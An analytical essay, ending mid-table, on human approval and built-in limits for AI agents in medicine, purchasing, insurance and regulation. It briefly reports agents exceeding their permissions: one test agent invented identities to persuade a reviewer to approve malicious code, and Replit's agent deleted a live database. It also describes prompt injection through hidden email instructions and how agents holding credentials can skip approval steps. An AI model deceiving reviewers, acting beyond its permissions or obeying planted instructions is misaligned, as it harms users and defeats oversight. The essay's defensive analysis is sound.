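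| Suspension | Suspend immediately, pending discussion. | No, because physicians already review every refill. The state can change or cancel the pilot. |

The officials' reply is strongest on the situation when the Board wrote. At that time, a physician had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy, as the Board wanted, so the officials could fairly say that patients were not yet receiving prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

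But the Board was objecting to the programme's direction, and the officials did not commit to keeping the approval step. They said that the programme must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The wording also shifts in Doctronic's statement, in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The company promised "physician oversight of every prescription" in the first phase and "continued physician involvement" after that.

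The two sides also disagree about what an assessment is. The officials listed almost everything that the Board said a doctor checks, and treated an AI's check of the same items as equivalent to a doctor's. They left out only the dose. The Board wants someone who can adjust it, but the state forbids the AI to change a treatment plan. A patient who needs a lower dose therefore depends on the AI to recognise this and escalate her case.

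On the question of consultation, the officials did not dispute that the Board was informed late. They pointed out that the Board is only advisory, and complained in a footnote that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They answered the charge about money only on the state's behalf. Doctronic clearly has a financial interest in the result, as any company in its place would.

### What European law requires

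European law calls for human involvement in two ways, but neither requires a person to approve every consequential action. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a welfare benefit normally meets that test, but refusing a £15 refund almost certainly doesn't.

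The right has exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often allows an automated decision to take effect before anyone reviews it, with human involvement only if someone asks. Stricter rules apply to health data.

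Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "accept". The review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap when it held that an automated score from the German credit agency SCHUFA can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

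Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how providers design high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises this as a duty to design the systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text on activeMind.legal, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

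Only paragraph 5 requires people to approve each output, and it covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them without changing Article 14's wording. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to a prescribing agent if regulators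 treated it as a medical device. Until the duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, remains the more useful protection for someone whom software has refused.

### What makes an approval genuine

An approval step protects people only if the agent takes the action that the person approved. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address.

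Suppose that at 10.00 she approves order 4471 for four pumps, at up to £2,000 each, to be delivered to the company's factory. At 10.02 the agent changes the order to twelve pumps, to be delivered to a warehouse she has never heard of. The spreadsheet may be a genuine correction from a colleague or a forgery.

With a weak gate, the purchasing software stores a note that order 4471 is approved, and the agent has the login to the supplier's website. If the agent edits the order after it is approved, the note stays in place and the twelve pumps go to the warehouse. An auditor would later find a log correctly showing that the employee approved order 4471. A face scan wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed only that it was she who approved the original order.

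Before approving an order, the employee needs to see the supplier, the items, the total cost and the address on the screen, along with the evidence for the purchase, such as the maintenance report showing that four pumps have failed. A button marked "Continue with agent action" doesn't show her what she is approving. Tsipursky would also give her a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else.

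Her approval must then cover only the version she saw. Software can check this with a hash, a short code computed from a document, which in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. The gate stores the hash of the order at 10.00 and computes it again just before the order goes out. At 10.02 the two hashes don't match, so the gate blocks the purchase and shows the employee the new quantity and address. Tsipursky would cancel an approval only after a material change, which is more convenient, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as material. For example, a changed house number matters, but a corrected spelling in the address may not.

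The approval must also expire, because the situation can change even if the order doesn't. Without an expiry, an approval from Monday could still be valid on Friday, after a colleague has bought the pumps elsewhere, and the hash would still match. Tsipursky suggests a window of about five minutes for a narrowly defined action.

Finally, software outside the model has to enforce the approval requirements, because an agent can lose a written instruction to wait, as Summer Yue's agent did. If the purchasing agent has the supplier's login, it can skip the approval step, by mistake or deliberately.

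### How Guarded Commits enforces an approval

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that meets most of these requirements. Its starting point is that, before agents, the person who approved a change to a company's code usually also held the login used to make it. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change on another screen, and nothing forces the agent to wait for approval.

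Their design moves the login to a small separate program, the adapter. The agent can only ask the adapter to act. Each approval goes into a ledger, a record that software can add to but not rewrite, along with the evidence that the reviewer saw. For the pumps, the adapter would place the order only if four conditions held:

1. The steps that led to this order included the right kind of approval. If the company requires the finance department to approve large orders, the maintenance manager's approval doesn't count. Trusted software reports the steps, never the model.
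2. The employee decided under the same version of the company's rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The order matches the hash in the approval record. If she edited it before approving, the record holds hashes of the original, her edit and the result.
4. Any approval that didn't come fresh from a person is valid. The system can reuse an old approval only if the circumstances match exactly and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary rights. A rule can replace the reviewer only if the company's policy allows it and the rule's own checks pass.

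The changed order fails the third condition, so it goes back to the employee. The adapter also accepts each approval only once per transaction, which stops the agent from buying the same pumps twice. The four conditions don't include a general time limit on a fresh approval, so a company would have to add Tsipursky's limit itself.

Bindschaedler and colleagues used 999 artificial workflows, some with deliberate faults, to test the algorithm that checks for missing approvals. It rejected every faulty workflow and accepted the rest. The researchers wrote the faults themselves, so the test shows that the algorithm works as intended, but not that it would withstand an agent trying to get around it.

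They also replayed 271,035 recorded human decisions from public data to see how many reviews the system could have skipped. It could skip a review by reusing an earlier decision on an identical case or by applying a rule. One rule approved changes only to a program's documentation, and another approved short, low-risk translations that passed automatic checks. The last column below gives the share of skipped reviews in which the system's answer differed from the person's decision.

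| Type of decision | Recorded cases | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement among skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Suggestions to writers | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

The translation rule did worst. People had changed about 63% of the translations it would have let through. The rule checked length, structure and specialist vocabulary, but some edits smoothed clumsy sentences or moved phrases, which none of those checks covered. This is decent evidence that people notice what a protocol omits, but not proof, because an editor may change a sentence that was already acceptable, and Bindschaedler and colleagues treat disagreement as different from error. The documentation rule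 did far better, so a narrow enough rule may lose very little.

They acknowledge that they haven't compared the design with an approval system in real use. The design can show that somebody approved this exact order under the current rules, but not that the approval was right. They also note that it fails if the agent can reach the login some other way, and that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach.

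### The load on reviewers

The main objection is that universal approval gives reviewers more than they can read. If a clinic's agent proposes 600 renewals a day and each needs three minutes of a doctor's attention, reviewing them all takes 30 hours. If the clinic has one doctor with six hours to spare, she has 36 seconds for each patient. She may begin carefully, but approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests multiply, will probably set in well before the end of the day. Her review would then be nominal, and the clinic might trust it more than it should. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

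Supporters can reply that the clinic should find five doctors for the work or cap the agent at the 120 renewals that one doctor can read properly. The software can enforce the cap by holding back further proposals once she reaches it. On this view, an employer that can't pay for enough reviewers should slow the agent down. The AI Act is consistent with this, since it will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, although it sets no limit on cases per reviewer.

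This answer works well for the purchasing department, which can hire another clerk or let the pumps wait until the afternoon. It works much less well where reviewers are scarce. Fortune reports that Utah's officials defend their programme partly on the grounds that rural clinicians are already overworked. A cap of 120 would leave 480 patients waiting each day. If patients vary as much as code changes do, reusing earlier approvals wouldn't help much either, since exact reuse saved less than 1% of code reviews.

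The workload also depends largely on which actions count as consequential, and people who favour human approval disagree about that. Tsipursky accepts that some low-risk tasks need no new human decision. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe. The Utah Medical Licensing Board takes the strictest position, treating every refill as a clinical decision, even for a tablet that the patient has taken for years without trouble.

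## The view that only high-risk actions need approval

Supporters of this view think a person should approve high-risk actions, but that asking the same person to approve everything else makes them worse at judging the risky ones. They therefore sort actions into risk tiers. A shop might let its agent send parcel updates without approval, have staff check a sample of small refunds every week, and hold each large payment until the finance manager approves it. The manager would then read ten requests a day instead of 600, and have time to phone a supplier whose invoice looks odd.

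Amazon recommends tiered human oversight to companies that build agents on its cloud service, AWS. Uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or leaves a serious decision unchecked, according to AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, because continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. A minister launched the first version of the framework in January, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is not legally binding.

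Researchers who study agent design have reached much the same position. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a dilemma in which too many prompts cause approval fatigue, while too few allow irreversible damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 papers, 26 security tools and 21 widely used agent products, many of them for programmers. As of April, 15 of the 21 could pause at least some actions until a person approved them.

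None of these sources reports a trial showing that tiers reduce harm. Amazon sells the software that enforces its tiers, IMDA relies on companies' accounts of their own systems, and Huang and Zhou propose a design. The adoption figures come mainly from public documentation and show what companies find workable rather than what is safe. So the case for tiers rests mostly on argument, and it depends on how well someone sorts the actions by risk.

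### Refuse, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou's gate runs each proposed action through three steps in a fixed order:

1. Deny rules block forbidden actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let listed low-risk actions through.
3. Anything that matches neither kind of rule goes to a person.

Suppose a clinic's agent writes emails to patients. A deny rule forbids sending medical records to an address that isn't in the patient's file, and an allow rule permits appointment reminders. If the agent attaches a record to a reminder and addresses it to a stranger, the email matches both rules, and the gate blocks it because deny rules come first. A reply to a question about side effects matches neither rule, so it waits for a nurse's approval.

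Step 3 protects the clinic when it forgets to write a rule, since nobody can list every action in advance. If the clinic connects the agent to a function for ordering wheelchairs but has no rule for it, the first wheelchair order waits for a person to approve it. If the system instead allowed every action that wasn't forbidden, the order would go out immediately.

AWS adds a middle tier. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A notification helps only if someone reads it while they can still undo the action. This works for a hotel booking with free cancellation until the evening, but is of little use for an email that the recipient may open within a minute.

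The rules also have to cover what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. IMDA suggests denying the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. Denial works for a payment, but a patient whose heart tablets run out on Friday could be harmed if the system denies her renewal, so a clinic would need someone on call.

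IMDA's most detailed example comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier where the agent acts once the employee who made the request confirms its proposal. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

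Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing software saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA's account gives no error rates. The company also describes every action in the lowest tier as reversible, which is doubtful. An impostor who requests a password reset will also confirm it, and reversing the reset after the next audit would not take back the information he had already read.

### Five criteria for sorting actions

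Reversibility is the first criterion in most schemes for deciding which actions need approval. An action usually becomes harder to undo once other people rely on it, and IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers a further obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

An assessment of harm should use the worst plausible result, because almost any action usually causes no harm. It should also consider who bears the harm. IMDA's list of risk factors has no separate entry for this, though the gym booking showed why it needs one.

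Sensitive data should be a separate criterion because nobody can undo a disclosure. IMDA adds that persistent memory increases the risk, since an agent may store personal details from one session and reveal them in another.

The last criterion is uncertainty about the facts, which is separate from the quality of the model. An agent may follow a renewal protocol perfectly and still renew the wrong drug because the clinic's record doesn't show that another hospital changed the prescription.

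These criteria only make sense when applied together. For example, IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every appointment reminder, even though an unnecessary reminder does almost no harm. The table applies all five criteria to nine invented cases.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm, and who bears it | Sensitive data | Doubt about the facts | Treatment |
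|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordering:** restock printer paper from the usual supplier | Yes, by returning it | A few dollars; the company | None | Little | Allow |
| **Ordering:** buy $40,000 of laptops from a new supplier | Hardly, once the money has gone | $40,000; the company | Bank details | Is the supplier genuine? | Ask |
| **Ordering:** prescribe an opioid painkiller to a new patient | No, once she has taken it | Addiction or death; the patient | Health record | Is her drug history complete? | Refuse, but let the agent draft |
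| **Messaging:** remind a patient of an appointment | No | A wasted trip; the patient | Appointment time | Little | Allow |
| **Messaging:** tell a patient to halve her dose | No, once she has acted on it | Serious illness; the patient | Health record | Is the last test recent enough? | Ask |
| **Messaging:** send a medical record to an address not on file | No | Loss of privacy; the patient | Health record | Whose address is it? | Refuse |
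| **Approval:** refund $20 for a late parcel | Partly | $20; the shop | Little | Was the parcel late? | Allow |
| **Approval:** agree to pay for a knee scan | Until the scan takes place | The price of the scan; the insurer | Health record | Does the request fit the rules? | Allow, then check a sample |
| **Approval:** refuse to pay for a back operation | By appeal, perhaps after weeks | Pain or disability; the patient | Health record | Is the file complete? | Ask a clinician |

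### When review is worth its cost

The criteria rank actions but don't set the threshold between "allow" and "ask". A short calculation can help set it. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the irreversible loss if it is, *d* the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops), and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay.

Without a gate, the expected loss on each action is *p* × *L*. With a gate, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*, but the company pays *c* every time. The gate is cheaper overall when

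*c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

In words, review pays when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs.

Suppose a shop pays $2 for each human review, and reviewers catch 70% of an AI agent's wrong actions. If the agent wrongly grants 2% of its $20 refunds, reviewing a refund prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $20 × 0.7 = $0.28. That is less than the review costs, so the shop should let the agent grant these refunds without approval. If 0.5% of the agent's $40,000 payments are wrong, reviewing a payment prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $40,000 × 0.7 = $140, so the shop should keep requiring approval for these payments.

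By the same figures, review saves more than it costs for refunds above about $143, with a 2% error rate, and for payments above about $571, with a 0.5% error rate. *L* counts only money that is never recovered, so if the bank could usually recover half of a mistaken payment, the payment threshold would double.

Companies rarely know *p* precisely, but a rough estimate is enough for extreme cases. Requiring approval for the $40,000 payment is worthwhile unless the agent makes fewer than one error in 14,000 payments, while requiring it for the $20 refund is worthwhile only if more than one refund in seven is wrong. Careful measurement matters mainly for actions near the threshold.

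The calculation also supports the claim that needless approvals weaken the useful ones. Suppose the finance manager reviews ten of the large payments a day, which prevents an average loss of $1,400. Her employer then adds 300 refunds to her queue, and her catch rate drops from 70% to 50% for everything. She now prevents $1,000 of losses on the payments and $60 on the refunds, so the company spends another $600 on reviews and prevents $340 less in losses. The drop to 50% is invented, and the actual size of *d* is discussed in the section on whether human reviewers catch the errors.

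Reviewers also refuse some correct actions, and *c* should include the cost of those refusals. If the manager blocks one in a hundred correct payments and each mistake costs $100 in late fees, *c* rises by about $1.

Some losses are hard to value in money. If a public office counts a wrongly refused housing benefit of $600 as a loss of $600, it leaves out the eviction that may follow and the claimant's interest in having an official listen to her. The office could set *L* very high to cover such things, but it would then only be choosing a number to fit a decision it had already made.

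The rule also treats each error as separate and random. A single mistake, such as a wrong date in the refund policy, could produce 10,000 wrong refunds overnight and cost the shop $200,000, even though each refund is too small to need review (see the section on whether automation makes errors larger). *p* also changes when people try to exploit the system. Once customers learn that the shop refunds anything up to $20 without a check, it will receive many false claims just under that limit.

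The most serious problem is that whoever calculates the loss from an error may count only their own losses. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $30,000 operation saves $30,000 unless the patient appeals. If the insurer counts only its own losses, its loss, *L*, is negative, and under the rule it would never review a refusal.

### Prior authorization and the gate on refusals

American lawmakers have themselves specified which decisions need human approval, and most require it only for refusals. The idea is older than today's AI models. Under Arkansas's Prior Authorization Transparency Act, a qualified employee may approve a request, but only a physician may refuse it.

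California passed the first state law limiting insurers' use of AI to deny care, according to Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. The law, SB 1120, took effect on 1 January 2025. AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials* says it bars insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity unless a licensed physician with relevant expertise has decided the case. The statute also allows other licensed health professionals who are competent in the clinical issue to decide. Insurers can still let software approve requests in seconds.

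Five more states followed in 2025, with different wording. Nebraska's law says that AI output can't be the *sole* basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The AMA quotes Texas's stricter law as barring an automated system from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". An insurer in Nebraska might argue that software wasn't the sole basis for a refusal because a doctor looked at it briefly, whereas the Texas wording would rule out even a partial role for the software. The final version of Arizona's law doesn't mention AI, but it requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgement.

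Seven more states passed laws in 2026, which RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) summarises.

| State and bill | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse on medical grounds |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review, but can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
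| Alabama, SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and consider the patient's own history |
| Colorado, HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional must review a medical denial before it goes out |
| Georgia, SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | No coverage decision may rest solely on AI, and a licensed provider must approve refusals |
| Utah, SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | A refusal must rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgement |
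| Illinois, SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person must review any decision to pay a claim at a lower rate than the provider billed |

Iowa's law states the asymmetry most directly. Georgia's may not be asymmetrical, since an automatic approval is also a coverage decision, and a strict reading would require a person for both approvals and denials. Digital Health Insights cites a count of nine states with such laws as of April, while RISE Health puts the total at more than a dozen.

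The American law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Congress hasn't passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare. But federal rules in force since 2024 cover Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that many older Americans choose over government-run Medicare. RISE Health reports that these plans must consider each patient's circumstances and have a clinician review denials.

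### Medicare's WISeR model

The government has also begun to use AI in its own version of Medicare, which until recently required prior authorization for very few services. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. A different technology company handles prior authorization requests in each state. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that the software checks requests against Medicare's existing rules, and that only licensed clinicians may recommend against payment.

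On paper, then, WISeR has the gate that the state laws require, but its payment rules undermine that gate. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes a finding by Congress's audit office that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the model, puts the companies' share of the savings at up to 25% and quotes a warning from CMS's own actuary that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS takes back the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this deters a company only from refusing patients who are likely to appeal.

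Early evidence suggests that the pilot has gone badly in places. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials, operational chaos and reports of patient harm. The group opposes the programme, but CMS's own letters raise similar problems. Hanson reports that between January and March the agency confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

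Requiring a clinician's signature doesn't reduce a backlog, because nobody has to sign a request that is still waiting. That is a good reason for state laws to cover delay as well as denial. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington State who couldn't walk because of back pain. The company refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four, so he waited seven weeks in all.

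Patients in the pilot states are receiving fewer of these services. The health economist Hannah Neprash and the physician Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also don't separate refusals from requests that doctors stopped making because of the paperwork. Requiring human approval for refusals can't protect patients whose doctors never submit a request.

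### Whether approval is the safe direction

The case for requiring human approval only for refusals of coverage depends on the assumption that a wrong approval does little harm. That's roughly true for many treatments, because the insurer loses some money and the patient gets care she may not have needed.

Skin substitutes are an expensive exception. Financial Express cites figures from the health policy organisation KFF showing that Medicare's average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and that skin substitutes alone cost $10.3 billion in 2024. Suppose a clinician's review costs $50 and catches 70% of wrong approvals. At $21,200 per service, review would save money if more than about one in 300 approvals was wrong. This slightly overstates the case, since Medicare can recover some mistaken payments and an unnecessary dressing may still do some good. Even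 so, it's hard to justify letting software approve such requests without a human check.

Wrong approvals can also injure the patient. Unnecessary knee surgery carries the risks of any surgery, and doctors worry more about wrongly approved prescriptions than about refused ones, for reasons described in the previous section. In commerce, approving a forged request to change a supplier's bank details is far more dangerous than refusing a genuine one, because the genuine supplier will phone to complain. In public administration, a claimant who receives a benefit by mistake may have to repay it years later, after spending it on rent.

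Wrong approvals are also harder to find than wrong refusals. A patient who is refused an operation can appeal, but one who has an unnecessary operation probably never learns it was a mistake. An organisation that lets software approve requests therefore needs to check a sample of the approvals itself. Whether it is safer to approve or refuse depends on the system, and someone has to work out *L* separately for "yes" and "no".

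### Context, accumulation and drift

Critics of tiers point out that the same type of action can be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Renewing a prescription for a blood thinner is routine, for example, but dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Dayos's own tiers show the difficulty, since access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes are in the highest, although granting someone access usually means changing their permissions.

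Supporters can answer by attaching conditions to the tiers, such as an amount, a known recipient or a recent test result. IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent does this in CodeBuddy, its coding agent. A programmer might approve a command that downloads documentation from a website, so that CodeBuddy can run it again without asking. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval.

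Some researchers want software to estimate the risk of each action as it arises. Wang and colleagues report that a research system called RTBAS did this in controlled experiments and stopped every targeted attack while losing only 2% of its usefulness. They say that none of the 21 products had adopted the approach, though their comparison lists Cursor as asking for approval when it estimates a high risk. Conditions and estimates both have drawbacks. Huang and Zhou warn that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are burdensome to maintain. If an AI model judges the risk, the safeguard depends on the model's ability to recognise doubtful cases.

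Conditions on single actions also can't catch a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm. With the payment threshold of $571, an agent could send a fraudulent supplier $40,000 in 100 payments of $400 without a person approving any of them. The agent needn't intend this, because the supplier can send 100 invoices. Data can leak in the same way. An agent that can read a customer list, write summaries and email a contractor without approval could email the contractor a summary of the list.

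Huang and Zhou accept the problem and propose nested limits on the total damage an agent can do, including budget caps, which the next section discusses. Another remedy is to have a person approve a whole plan instead of each step. Wang and colleagues found that Devin, a coding agent, submits its plan for approval and later submits the finished code. A plan shows the overall purpose better than 100 separate requests do, but it hides details, and an agent often has to change its plan while working.

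The best-supported objection is that tiers loosen over time. Many agents offer an "always allow" button next to "allow", and busy users have good reason to click it. Wang and colleagues found that this was the most common way products reduced the number of approval requests, and that each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Only two of the 21 products, Cursor and OpenClaw, had a proper way to narrow permissions again. Wang and colleagues also link a July 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, to overly broad permissions that let the agent change live data during development work.

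Permissions that expire would slow this drift. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a particular command is permanent for that project. A less intrusive option is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything outside, and to ask for approval only when it needs to act outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. Sandboxing works well for code, which a programmer can test in isolation, but a prescription or a payment has no effect until it leaves the sandbox.

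Organisations, like individual users, can loosen their tiers. Dayos plans to reconsider whether its agent could take over some of the riskiest requests as safeguards improve, but IMDA describes no rule for moving a type of request back to human approval after an error. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals, because a low rate may mean that they are approving without reading. A manager could instead take the same low rate to mean that the agent is almost always right, and stop requiring approval. Someone would have to check a sample of the approved actions independently to find out which explanation is correct.

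## The view that built-in limits protect better than approval

Supporters of this view put most of their effort into hard limits in the receiving software because they would rather rely on those than on people noticing problems. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct orders may approve the next one without reading it, and an AI model may misread its instructions or lose them. A server that rejects every order above £10,000 applies that rule the same way all day.

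An agent can also mislead a reviewer into approving an action, but a built-in limit such as a spending cap would still apply. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents across 122 test runs, according to SC Media. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve the code.

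Security engineers have reasoned this way for half a century. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The programmer Simon Willison applies similar reasoning to agents. He warns against letting one agent read private data, read text from strangers and send data out, because an instruction hidden in that text could make it leak the data. Financial regulators adopted hard limits because trading programs had become too fast for anyone to approve their orders.

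### Limits on orders and messages

Suppose a factory uses an agent to buy spare parts. Under least privilege, the agent's account can place orders with parts suppliers but cannot pay invoices or change a supplier's bank details. An agent that summarises customers' complaints can likewise read the mailbox but not send from it. An insurer could give its approval software a function for approving requests but none for refusing them, so every refusal has to come from a clinician's account.

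A list of approved recipients restricts where goods, money and messages can go. A factory's purchasing software might allow orders only from known suppliers and deliveries only to the factory's address, and a clinic's mail server might let the agent write only to addresses in patients' files. The list protects nobody if the agent can add to it, because someone could then use a forged email to trick the agent into adding them.

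Caps limit how much an agent can spend. The factory might allow £10,000 for a single order and £25,000 for all orders in a week. The weekly cap stops an agent from splitting a large sum into small orders, but it has to cover all suppliers together. Dakota, a payments company, warns in its documentation that otherwise each payee has a separate budget, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend without anyone approving the increase.

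Spending caps do little to restrain messages, which cost almost nothing to send. A clinic can instead use a rate limit, which restricts how many messages its agent can send in a given period. If the agent normally sends 40 reminders an hour, the clinic might set the limit at 60. If a wrong date then got into the template for all 9,000 patients, 60 people would receive it in the first hour, and staff would have time to stop the rest.

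A cancellation period delays an action for a set time. Unlike a gate, it then lets the action go ahead unless someone objects. Under American federal rules, people who send money abroad can generally cancel within 30 minutes of paying. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a sender who notices her own mistake but doesn't help an owner who is asleep while her agent works. The factory could easily hold its orders until the next morning, but a clinic couldn't hold an urgent test result that long.

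Automatic shutdown stops the agent altogether when something looks wrong, for example when a tenth of its messages bounce or three suppliers in a row reject its orders. Shutdown can also do harm if nobody takes over the work. A clinic can manage for an afternoon without appointment reminders, but if the agent also passes on urgent results, someone has to receive them instead.

### Hiding a tool until the agent needs it

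Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent whose job changes with every request. An email assistant needs to send mail when its owner asks for a reply, but not when she asks for a summary. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes changing the agent's permissions at each step. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), hides a high-risk tool, such as a send or delete function, until the task requires it and a trusted step has established a particular fact.

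Someone first writes a record for each tool, giving what it needs, what it produces and whether its risk is low, medium or high. For a risky tool, the record also names the fact that must come first. Sending an email is high-risk and requires a confirmed recipient. If the owner asks the agent to answer Dana's email about the budget, the software repeats these steps until the reply has gone:

1. It works out a route from the present state to the goal, such as search, read, draft, send.
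2. It selects the tools for the next step on that route and hides all the others.
3. It also hides a selected tool if the tool is risky and the required fact is missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish the missing fact. If no trusted tool can do so, it stops and asks for a person's help.

If the owner wants only a summary, the model doesn't need a tool for sending messages. Without one, it couldn't forward the thread to a stranger, even if Dana's email contained a hidden instruction to do so.

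Several routes may lead to the same goal, and the software picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk points

A low-risk tool has 0 risk points, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses *λ* (lambda), which sets how strongly the software avoids risk. With *λ* = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the software will take a safe route seven steps longer. With *λ* = 0.5, it adds 2. At that setting, the software chose high-risk shortcuts that it then lacked authorisation to use, and about 11% of the test tasks failed. These failures did no damage, because the software blocked the shortcuts.

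Iyer and Babu tested RACG in a simulated office with about 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They used 182 tasks, 80 of which made a high-risk tool look useful before the agent was authorised to use it. For each of those 80, they planted a malicious instruction in an email or file in three different wordings, making 240 attacks. Instead of an AI model, they used a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool it needed. No real model could do worse, so the results isolate the effect of choosing which tools are visible.

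| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible at each step | Attacks that succeeded |
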